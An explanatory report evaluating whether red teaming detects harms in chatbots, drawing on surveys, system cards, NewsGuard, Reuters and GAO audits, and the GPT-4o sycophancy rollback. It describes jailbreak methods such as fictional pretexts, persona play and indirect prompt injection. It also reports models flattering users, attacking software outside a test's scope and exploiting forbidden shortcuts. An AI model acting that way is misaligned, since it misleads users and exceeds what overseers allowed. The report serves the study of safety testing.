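# Can red teaming detect harmful behaviour in deployed language models?

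## What red teaming is and what it means to detect a harm

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Testers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do this by writing to it. They ask for things the developer does not want the model to provide, rephrase when it refuses, and record what it produces. Developers do this before they release a model, and some continue afterwards. Governments have also taken an interest. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, reports that a 2023 US executive order on AI safety mentioned red teaming eight times.

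People outside the companies still get harmful material from released models, including conspiracy propaganda and scam emails. Whether this means red teaming failed depends on what the testers did before release and what one expects a test to detect.

### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict text on a very large collection of writing. At this stage the model will continue almost anything a user types and has no particular tendency to refuse. The developer then trains it to refuse, partly on data from red teaming.

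Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early version of this process at the AI developer Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and asked them to get a chatbot to behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a separate "preference model", which scores replies. A low score means people would probably find the reply harmful. They then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the preference model to score its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. A chatbot can avoid all harm by declining every request, so the researchers trained the preference model to reward helpfulness as well.

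In this process, the model generalises from examples rather than following written rules, such as a rule against helping with fraud, and it is difficult to predict how far it will generalise. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger chatbots were harder to attack if they were trained in this way, but not if they were only given sample conversations showing good behaviour. The trained chatbots still gave some very harmful replies.

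A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harmful use. Besides training models to refuse harmful requests, developers place filters around them, check accounts and monitor use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends), sandboxing (running it in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Testers may therefore attack the bare model or the whole product. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent, may work on only one of them.

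### Origins in war games and computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American simulations of the Cold War kept the convention, with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s companies hired similar groups, then called "tiger teams", to test theirs.

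Red teaming changed considerably when it was applied to language models. A security red team tries to break into a building or network much as a real attacker would. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University pointed out in 2023 that red teaming a chatbot may involve no hacking, and that some experts consider it closer to stress testing. Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming began as a way to question the assumptions behind a plan, including whether to go ahead with it, whereas AI companies mostly apply it to a finished model. A team that only types prompts into a chatbot will not ask who will use it or what other software it will connect to.

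### Who tests, and what happens to the results

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and examined six early red-teaming exercises that organisations had described publicly. Five of the exercises tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Their main finding was that the exercises had little in common beyond being called red teaming. They differed in purpose (some looked for risks to national security, others for "harmful" behaviour in general), in what they tested, in setting, and in what followed from the results.

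The setting includes the people. Feffer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of team:

- Experts whom the developer picks from inside or outside the company, in fields such as law, healthcare or national security. They had few limits on time, and two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before release. They usually reached the model through the same kind of interface that paying customers use, though some received versions without safeguards.
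- Crowds, either paid workers or members of the public. They had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and no access beyond that interface.
- Other language models, which generate attacks automatically. Here the limits are computing power and the number of prompts, and the developer usually needs full access to the inner workings of the model under attack.

These arrangements influence what a team finds. People short of time return to attacks that work quickly, and Feffer and colleagues warn that risks that take more effort to expose may go untested. Ganguli and colleagues saw this repetition among their workers, whom they paid per set of five conversations. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, and roughly 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

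The organisations also handled the results differently. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, and only one to the release of a full set of attacks. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers instead proposed or made changes, such as further training, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the changes had worked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". However, they rely on public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also report that in all six cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed.

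The field does not seem to have settled on a definition since. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of attack prompts. Depending on their training, some regarded red teaming as open exploration and others as a classification task. The collections also define harm differently. In the one that Ganguli and colleagues released, harm is whatever the workers judged to be harmful, while HarmBench, a widely used set from 2024, has a fixed list of categories. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without any change in its behaviour.

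### A system card from 2026

Developers now report much of this work in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September with the release of that model. (OpenAI has since brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November.)

Much of the testing is automated. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreaks concerning biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, and reported the share that Astra refused. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, so that the test would measure more than memorisation of earlier attacks. In a harder version, attackers held a conversation with Astra and adapted to its answers. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.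 OpenAI ran both tests without the filters applied in public use.

Outside organisations also tested Astra. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools, tested it against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for a user. With safeguards on and 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested for harm that the model might do on its own initiative. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and checked whether the model attacked software projects outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

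OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) refers to a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and "remediation", and to regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. It does not list the fix made for each finding. Feffer and colleagues made the same complaint about the earlier exercises.

The card explains what its numbers mean more carefully than the earlier cards in the survey. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. In one test, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in a set of very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds that this zero rate does not establish that Astra would respect every such limit in real use. Six days after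 publication, OpenAI revised the card to make the same point about its alignment tests more generally.

### Four meanings of "detect"

These cautions are necessary because "red teaming detects harmful behaviour" can mean at least four things:

1. It shows that a behaviour can occur.
2. It estimates how often the behaviour occurs.
3. It finds every kind of harmful behaviour.
4. It shows that a behaviour is absent.

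It is much harder to show that a harmful behaviour is absent from a model than to show that it occurs. Suppose that a chatbot refuses to write scam emails unless the user asks for a scene in a stage play. Anna sends it 500 direct requests, each worded differently, and it refuses them all. Ben asks once for a scene in which a swindler reads his latest email aloud, and receives a scam email that he could send. Ben's result shows that the chatbot can write scam emails, however many refusals Anna receives. Anna has a clean result, meaning a test in which no harmful output appeared, but it does not show that the behaviour is absent, and more direct requests would not reveal the exception.

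One request that produces a behaviour is enough to show that the behaviour can occur. Showing that it is absent would require checking every possible request, which a tester cannot do because a chatbot accepts any text. Even repeating a single request would not entirely settle how a model responds to it, since these models choose their words partly at random and may grant a request they previously refused.

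Even the claim that a harm occurred needs two qualifications. First, people often disagree about whether an output is harmful. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the attacks on a five-point scale of success, agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49. Some outputs also require expertise to judge; a crowdworker who obtains instructions for a bomb, for example, may not know whether they would work. Second, the result applies only to the system tested. A jailbreak of Astra without its filters shows what the model can produce, but not that a customer could obtain the same thing.

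Estimating how often a harm occurs requires a stated set of requests and a stated rule for scoring the answers. The harm rate is the share of those requests that yields a harmful output. Red teams generally report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of their own attempts that succeeded and depends heavily on who was attacking and how hard they tried. In the exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but this does not mean that 35% of ordinary conversations would have gone wrong. The rate can also change sharply with the wording of a test. When the UK AI Security Institute changed its instructions to Astra, the share of runs with an attack fell from about 12% to 0.4%, and both figures are valid for the conditions in which the institute measured them.

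Finding every kind of harm depends on coverage, which is how much of the range of possible harmful uses a test has tried. A large number of attacks does not guarantee broad coverage. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks and found none that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code and the researchers considered such attacks possible. The collection also lacked a type of jailbreak that staff had already found informally, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. The researchers describe the space of possible harms as "unknown and unbounded".

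The 2023 DEF CON event is an even clearer case, because its organisers fixed the targets in advance. More than 2,200 people attacked eight models in 50-minute sessions, according to *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society. Participants worked through 21 set challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, and judges accepted about half of all submissions. This is a good way to show that particular weaknesses exist, but, as Friedler and colleagues observe, it could not reveal a weakness that nobody had thought to include.

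They conclude more generally that red teaming works well when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw, as with the credit card number, and when the developer has committed resources to fixing what testers find. They add that it works poorly for contested qualities such as fairness, and that it cannot certify a system, because it assesses the system only on the tests that people ran.

CSET (2025) similarly argues, in a post that draws on a workshop with researchers, officials and companies, that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. It recommends treating a result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", since a different team, a new version of the model or an improved filter might produce a different result. Companies and policymakers nevertheless tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise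 that the model will be safe. CSET even says that red teaming does not improve security and only attempts to measure it. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, define red teaming to include updating the model afterwards. The disagreement is largely about terminology, but CSET's usage has a practical advantage because it separates finding a problem from fixing it, and a developer can do the first without the second.

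If the tests resemble real use, a red-teaming exercise that finds no instance of a harm can still put an upper limit on how often that harm occurs, but it cannot bring the limit down to zero. The calculation of this limit comes later in the report.

### Four ways a harm reaches users despite testing

A harmful output from a released model can have four explanations, and each requires a different remedy. One is that the red team missed it.

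| How the harm reached users | What the developer knew at release | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody found it | Nothing about this harm | Test records contain no success of this kind, yet the tested version has the weakness |
| The developer found it and accepted it | That the harm could occur | A report from before release describes the harm, and the developer released the model anyway |
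| The developer found it and fixed it incompletely | That the harm had occurred, and that a fix was in place | Records show a fix, and a variant of the original attack gets past it |
| It arose after the test | Nothing, since the tested system did not have it | The released system has the weakness and the tested version does not |

Red teaming may miss a harm because it involved too little effort or the wrong testers, or because no one could reasonably have imagined the use that led to the harm. One of the first two reasons explains the missing attacks on code generation in 2022, since the researchers suggest that domain experts might have supplied them.

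Developers accept known harms more often than the word "missed" implies. All six exercises in the survey by Feffer and colleagues found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release a model. The 2023 GPT-4 system card, for instance, included harmful answers that testers had obtained before the launch. A developer may reasonably accept a harm because it judges the harm minor, expects a filter to catch it, or finds that a stricter model would refuse too many legitimate requests. But the decision is the developer's, and better red teaming would not have changed what it knew.

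Training by example can easily leave a fix incomplete. If Ben reports his stage-play attack, the developer can train the chatbot to refuse to write scam emails in plays, but the chatbot may or may not then refuse to write them in film scripts. Regression tests on the original attack will pass either way. OpenAI's use of an attacker that Astra was not trained against is informative because it tests whether a fix extends beyond the examples that prompted it.

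Harms that arise after the test come from changes to the system or its surroundings. The developer may update the model or loosen a filter, and another company may build the model into an app that connects to a search engine or other online services. CSET notes that testing the model alone will not reveal failures that arise from these connections. Majumdar and colleagues add that users and attackers also change their behaviour, and conclude that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

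A harm discovered after release counts as one the red team did not find only if the weakness behind it was already present in the version the team examined. For example, a jailbreak invented a month after release meets this condition if it would have worked on that version. If it works only because the developer has since given the model access to email, the harm arose after the test.

An outsider who gets a chatbot to write a scam email has shown that the behaviour can occur, but usually cannot tell which of the four explanations applies. Finding out would require the developer's test records, the history of its fixes and access to the version it tested. For three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the public received no specific examples of what the testers had found.

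## What outside testers obtained from released chatbots

Since early 2023, journalists, scientists and government auditors have tested publicly available chatbots and published what they obtained. Each test focused on a particular kind of harmful material. Testers obtained propaganda and scam emails in separate tests that used different methods, so a high success rate for one does not imply a high rate for the other.

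### Propaganda

*Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently* (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023) describes an early test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims. NewsGuard's analysts took 100 prominent false stories from its database, such as the claim that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was staged. In January 2023 they prompted ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, to put forward each story, for example as a news article, a Twitter thread or a television script. It produced 80 of the 100. In March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, three analysts gave the same prompts to the paid version of ChatGPT that ran on the new model. It produced all 100, including the 20 that GPT-3.5 had refused to write even after several attempts.

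Both figures are harm rates. NewsGuard used a strict rule that counted an answer as misinformation if it contained false or misleading claims, even if the chatbot went on to debunk them. GPT-3.5 attached a disclaimer to 51 of its 100 responses, and GPT-4 to 23. If NewsGuard had counted only false stories without a disclaimer, GPT-4 would have scored 77 and GPT-3.5 between 29 and 49, depending on how many of its disclaimers accompanied a false story. GPT-4 does worse under either rule, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the rule.

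OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Arvanitis and colleagues saw their results as a reason to doubt the company's safety claims. However, OpenAI's figure came from internal evaluations, and a model can improve on one set of requests while getting worse on another. Part of the change may also be because GPT-4 writes better. The analysts found that GPT-4 was better at imitating a particular person or news outlet, and that its false stories were generally longer and more detailed.

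NewsGuard has continued to test chatbots, but in ways that make the later results hard to compare with the earlier ones:

| Date | Chatbots | False claims used | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 100 from the database, all published before September 2021 | 80% |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | The same 100 | 100% |
| August 2023 | ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Google's Bard | A random sample of 100 from the database | 98% and 80% |
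| August 2024 | 10 leading chatbots | Claims on topics in the news | 18% |
| August 2025 | 10 leading chatbots | Claims on topics in the news | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 leading chatbots | 10 claims on topics in the news | More than 28% |

Only the January and March 2023 tests used the same prompts about the same stories. In *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard Still Spread Misinformation*, Brewster and Sadeghi (2023) concluded from the August 2023 test that developers had made no progress in six months. But that test used a new sample of stories, so the difference between 100 and 98 doesn't show whether there was progress. They also described the result as an "80 to 98 percent likelihood of false claims on leading topics in the news", which could mislead readers because the percentages apply to prompts built around known falsehoods, not to ordinary questions about the news.

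The later audits used different prompts and questions and averaged results over many chatbots, so the fall from 98% in 2023 to 18% in 2024 does not mean that chatbots became five times safer.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in false answers from 18% to 35% between 2024 and 2025 to web search. Chatbots that can look up current events rarely decline to answer, and some of what they find is propaganda planted for them. The share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the other answers were free of the false claim, their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%, a real deterioration but much less than a doubling.

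These audits also cover a different harm from NewsGuard's 2023 test, which tested for misuse by asking for propaganda as a propagandist would. They test whether a chatbot misleads ordinary users by repeating a planted story when asked about the news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) continues this testing with 10 false claims that were spreading online at the time. With so few claims, the average could change noticeably if the analysts happened to choose harder ones.

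NewsGuard sells data on false claims, so it may benefit if AI developers believe they need such data. On the other hand, Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* notes that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also backs NewsGuard. Neither interest shows that the scores are wrong. But the database is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the 100 stories were a fair selection.

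Scientists carried out a different kind of test in London on 25 October 2023. According to the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science spent two hours trying to get false scientific claims out of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The Royal Society ran the event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that audits AI systems. Each student played two of four roles:

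- a "Good Samaritan", who spreads falsehoods with good intentions
- a "profiteer", who wants to sell something
- an "attention hacker", who enjoys causing disruption
- a "coordinated influence operator", who runs a campaign to advance an agenda.

The students submitted more than 260 responses from the model, most of which contained apparent misinformation. One was an advertisement for an imaginary clean-burning oil product, with invented statistics attributed partly to the US Environmental Protection Agency. TIME, which had a reporter at the event, described an advertising campaign that urged parents to give all children a dengue vaccine, although doctors do not recommend it for those who have never had the disease. The students were more successful in the malicious roles than as Good Samaritans, but the model told one student who simply asked about long COVID that it did not exist.

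The organisers told students to submit a conversation once the model had produced what the challenge required, so the 260 responses are mainly attempts that students thought had worked. The Royal Society gives no count of failed attempts, so "most of 260" is not a success rate. Its staff also graded the responses quickly, using a simplified set of criteria.

Some safeguards worked. Llama 2 generally refused to produce familiar falsehoods about COVID-19 and climate change, but it did worse on specialised scientific topics. The Royal Society concluded that scientists make useful testers because they know which obscure questions to ask. This supports Ganguli and colleagues' suggestion that their own collection of attacks had gaps because their workers lacked expertise. However, the students had no training in attacking language models, and the organisers thought such training would have made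 them more effective.

Specialists have continued to obtain conspiracy material from newer chatbots. In 2026 the World Jewish Congress brought more than 45 experts on antisemitism and online hate to New York for two days to test chatbots. Conspiracy Watch, a French organisation that took part, reports that several chatbots produced Holocaust denial and, in some cases, instructions for attacking Jews. The organisers have not yet published their full findings. Conspiracy Watch's account doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so it is evidence that chatbots still produce such material but can't be used to estimate how often.

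### Scam emails

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested whether six chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. Phishing means tricking someone into revealing sensitive information, usually with a message that appears to come from a trustworthy organisation. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. They mostly refused when a reporter made the fraudulent purpose clear, but all six wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext.

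Some chatbots refused inconsistently. Grok refused to write an email persuading older people to hand over their life savings, then wrote one when a reporter asked again a few minutes later in a new conversation. In a similar test, ChatGPT and Meta AI also refused at first and complied in a new conversation, while Claude and Gemini refused every time. A tester who made each request only once might have judged Grok safe or unsafe depending on which conversation came first.

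Reuters went further than NewsGuard by testing whether the chatbots' emails could deceive people. Fred Heiding, a Harvard University researcher who studies phishing, helped recruit 108 older volunteers through two organisations in California. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. The reporters selected the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive from several dozen that the chatbots had written, and Heiding sent several to each volunteer. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link.

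People clicked on five of the nine emails: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and the study left out Gemini's because there were too few volunteers to test a sixth chatbot. Reuters warns against using these results to rank the chatbots. About a dozen people clicked, so one unusually persuasive email could change the order.

For comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated scams to their own employees. Of the millions of emails they sent in a year, 5.8% succeeded. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, while the 11% is a share of people, each of whom had several chances to click, so the two figures don't show that chatbot emails are twice as effective. The groups also differed in age and circumstances, and the reporters had chosen the most convincing emails. The study included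 no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether a criminal would gain anything by using a chatbot.

In reply, Google acknowledged that some of Gemini's responses broke its policies. It said that it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards, but would not give details. Anthropic said that phishing violates its rules and that it may suspend users who attempt it. OpenAI declined to comment on the results, but said that it relies on several layers of safety, including investigators who look for abuse. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

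### Plans for violent attacks

*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes much graver requests, made by investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. In spring 2026 they tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling the companies. GAO chose these four because they were the most widely used. It randomly assigned two to receive requests about a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two to receive requests about an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage.

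All four chatbots produced information that GAO considered usable in an attack, including specific targets, and the investigators needed less than 12 hours for each. They triggered at least one safeguard in every chatbot, such as a refusal, the removal of information or an account suspension, but got past these with techniques that GAO describes as common. GAO has withheld the techniques and the prompts, and it does not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

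GAO then checked the plans through research, site surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable, though they contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a plan overlooked, and an attack date that did not match the intended event. For safety reasons, the investigators changed some of the checks and did not test every instruction. GAO therefore claims only that the information could help someone plan an attack, not that the attack would succeed.

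GAO published the report on 18 November 2026 with written replies from all four companies, which raised several objections:

- **Sample size.** According to MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results did not support comparisons between chatbots.
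- **No baseline.** FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that GAO had not measured what a person could achieve without a chatbot.
- **Authorship of the plans.** The investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to distinguish more clearly between what ChatGPT had contributed and what had come from elsewhere.
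- **Age of the models.** All four companies said that they had improved their products since the tests.

The objection about sample size does not affect GAO's main finding, that each of the four chatbots can produce such information. With a single test per chatbot, however, GAO cannot estimate how often an attempt would succeed or determine whether one company's safeguards are better than another's. The random assignment does not help with the comparison, because no chatbot faced both scenarios.

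The complaint about the baseline is stronger. On the report's web page, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but says that the chatbots could turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Yet IBTimes UK reports that GAO, in its response to Anthropic, said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. GAO timed the investigators with a chatbot but had no comparable group working without one, so the tests do not establish the claim about weeks or months, though it may be correct.

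OpenAI tried to show that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer by giving it the requests that had produced 325 of ChatGPT's responses. It said that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI also said that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. GAO has not verified these claims. Even if they are accurate, repeating a fixed list of requests is an easier test than the investigators' test, because the investigators could change their approach after each refusal. The regression tests in OpenAI's system card also don't adapt to the model's answers.

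These numbers also help explain why the companies and GAO viewed the same tests so differently. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who presented the findings, said that one company had gone through more than 300 of the prompts and found that about a third received harmless answers, a third refusals and a third something safer than the investigators had asked for. That is a good result if judged by the share of prompts handled well. But GAO wanted to know whether a persistent user could assemble a plan, and a few bad answers may be enough for that. If the three responses that OpenAI identified were among the 325 it reviewed, fewer than 1% of the answers fell short by its own standards, and the investigators still obtained what they wanted.

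### Did the developers red-team these models?

These tests do not provide enough evidence to conclude that red teaming cannot detect harmful text, although that conclusion has some plausible grounds, since developers red-teamed the models before release and outsiders later obtained such text from them.

OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4. For the other models, these sources contain mostly general statements. In October 2024, GAO listed red teaming among developers' common practices and noted that developers recognised their models might remain open to attack. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company tests its safeguards internally and with outside experts. Meta told Reuters it continues to "stress test" its products. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, so its article contains no evidence about what they had tested.

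Readers cannot tell from such statements whether a team looked for the harm that outsiders later found, how hard it tried, or which version of the model it examined. A company that had tested a chatbot mainly for advice on biological weapons could truthfully say that it had red-teamed the product. If the chatbot later wrote a scam email, that would be little evidence about whether red teaming can detect scam emails, because nobody had looked for them.

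### Was the text harmful?

Some of the outputs are more clearly harmful than others. NewsGuard and Reuters requested text that a propagandist or criminal would want, but a teacher might also want a conspiracy article to show students how such articles work, and a company might want a phishing email to train its staff. The volunteers' clicks show that some of the emails could deceive people, and GAO's consultations with experts are better evidence about the attack plans than a tester's own impression would be.

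Google accepted that Gemini's phishing emails broke its policies, and OpenAI accepted that some of ChatGPT's responses to GAO broke its own. Outside testers therefore obtained material that the developers had intended to prevent.

The published tests may still make this look easier than it is. A newspaper is more likely to run a story about chatbots that helped with a fraud than one about chatbots that refused, so unsuccessful tests may never be published. The same selection can occur within a test, as when the students in London submitted only what they considered successes. Inferring a general rate from the published successes is therefore risky, but the selection does not cast doubt on any individual success.

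### What OpenAI's testers had reported about GPT-4

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from harmful outputs after release that the behaviour went undetected before release. Readers can check this step for GPT-4 because OpenAI included a system card in its March 2023 technical report on the model.

Reuters quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4 was "useful for some subtasks of social engineering (like drafting phishing emails)". Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up passwords or other sensitive information. One of OpenAI's testers had used the model to draft emails targeting a company's employees. OpenAI also said it had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. More than two years later, Reuters had little trouble getting phishing emails from ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5.

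On propaganda, Arvanitis and colleagues quote OpenAI's expectation that GPT-4 would be better than GPT-3 at producing "realistic, targeted content", and its warning that people might use the model to mislead others. In the system card, OpenAI also wrote that its red-teaming results suggested GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially when working with a human editor. But it thought the model's tendency to invent facts would make it less useful where reliability mattered.

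So OpenAI's testers had detected both kinds of harm before outsiders tested GPT-4, but the remedy failed. Of the four ways a harm can reach users despite testing, phishing fits the incomplete fix, since OpenAI described a countermeasure but the behaviour persisted. Propaganda could be another incomplete fix or a risk that OpenAI decided to accept. OpenAI's rules prohibited using its services for disinformation, but NewsGuard succeeded in all 100 of its attempts, which suggests that the model's training did little to enforce those rules against such requests.

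Aviv Ovadya, who runs a non-profit concerned with the social effects of technology, helped test GPT-4 in 2022. When Reuters told him how easily its reporters had obtained phishing emails, a problem testers already knew about, he replied, "It's frustrating that we couldn't have done more to address this."

Someone could object that OpenAI's testers had detected the harm only in a general sense. Knowing that GPT-4 can draft a phishing email is different from knowing that it will still do so after being trained to refuse. If OpenAI believed that this training had solved the problem, it missed the weakness that remained in the released version.

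This objection has some force, but the remaining weakness was not hard to find. Three NewsGuard analysts with a list of 100 stories found it in GPT-4 within weeks of release. If OpenAI missed it, probably either nobody repeated this kind of test on the final version, or those who did used requests too similar to the training examples. In either case, more red teaming would probably have helped.

The GPT-4 system card covers only that model, so it cannot show what xAI or DeepSeek knew about theirs. The replies to GAO also do not show whether any company had already obtained similar attack plans in its own tests. Anthropic said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", which suggests it expected some jailbreaks to succeed and relied on other safeguards to limit the damage. That statement does not show whether Anthropic knew of the weakness that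 GAO used.

### The outside tests were red teaming too

Another difficulty with the argument is that the tests it cites as proof that red teaming does not work are themselves successful examples of red teaming. NewsGuard used the term in the title of its August 2023 report, and the Royal Society used it for its event. The exercises detected harmful behaviour, often with modest resources. The students in London needed two hours and no training, and GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours for each chatbot.

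Where outside testers found something that a developer's own team had missed, they may have had different expertise, as the scientists did, or a clearer idea of what a particular criminal would want. They also had no product to launch. These are reasons to involve a wider range of testers before release and to give them enough time.

Stronger evidence against red teaming would be a case in which outsiders obtained a specific harm from a released system after the developer's team had searched the same version for it, with reasonable effort and suitable expertise, and found nothing. One such case would show only that the team had missed the harm, but a pattern of them would suggest that red teaming is unreliable for harms of that type. None of the published tests comes with the records needed to establish such a case, and the available record for GPT-4 suggests that it was not one.

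Members of the public obtained propaganda, scam emails and plans for attacks from released chatbots despite red teaming before release and whatever fixes followed it. A developer therefore claims too much by telling the public that a model is safe because experts have red-teamed it, even if the experts found every one of these problems.

All of these outside testers already knew what they were looking for. NewsGuard had a list of false stories, Reuters wanted phishing emails, and GAO chose its two scenarios after talking with experts. Propaganda, fraud and bomb-making were familiar dangers long before chatbots, so a developer's red team could have looked for them too. Finding them is not evidence that testers would find a harm nobody had thought to look for.

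## Harms that came to light only when people used the models

Some harms have come to light without anyone looking for them, because a model behaved badly while people were using it. OpenAI's published accounts of several such cases give some idea of what the company had tested beforehand, how long the problem took to surface, and whether testers had missed it or had found it but not fixed it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

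On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company reviewed such updates before release:

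- Fixed sets of questions measured ability in maths, coding and conversation, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do directly.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and OpenAI studied their reactions.

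OpenAI also used red teaming, but only for its most advanced models and for products that brought new risks. It did not say that it had red teamed this update.

None of the tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the review. The update did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

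The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also measured thumbs-up ratings in its A/B tests. People often like replies that agree with them, so a flattering model could get good ratings in both training and the test.

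OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday, users had exposed the problem. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case comes closest to a harm that nobody found, because the weakness was present in the version OpenAI tested and no tester named it. The testers' description of the model as "slightly off" could have meant many things, and a company cannot properly weigh a harm that nobody has described. This weakens the argument that the testers detected the harm and OpenAI accepted the risk. More testers might not have helped, since OpenAI could again have given good user ratings more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the A/B results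 look good.

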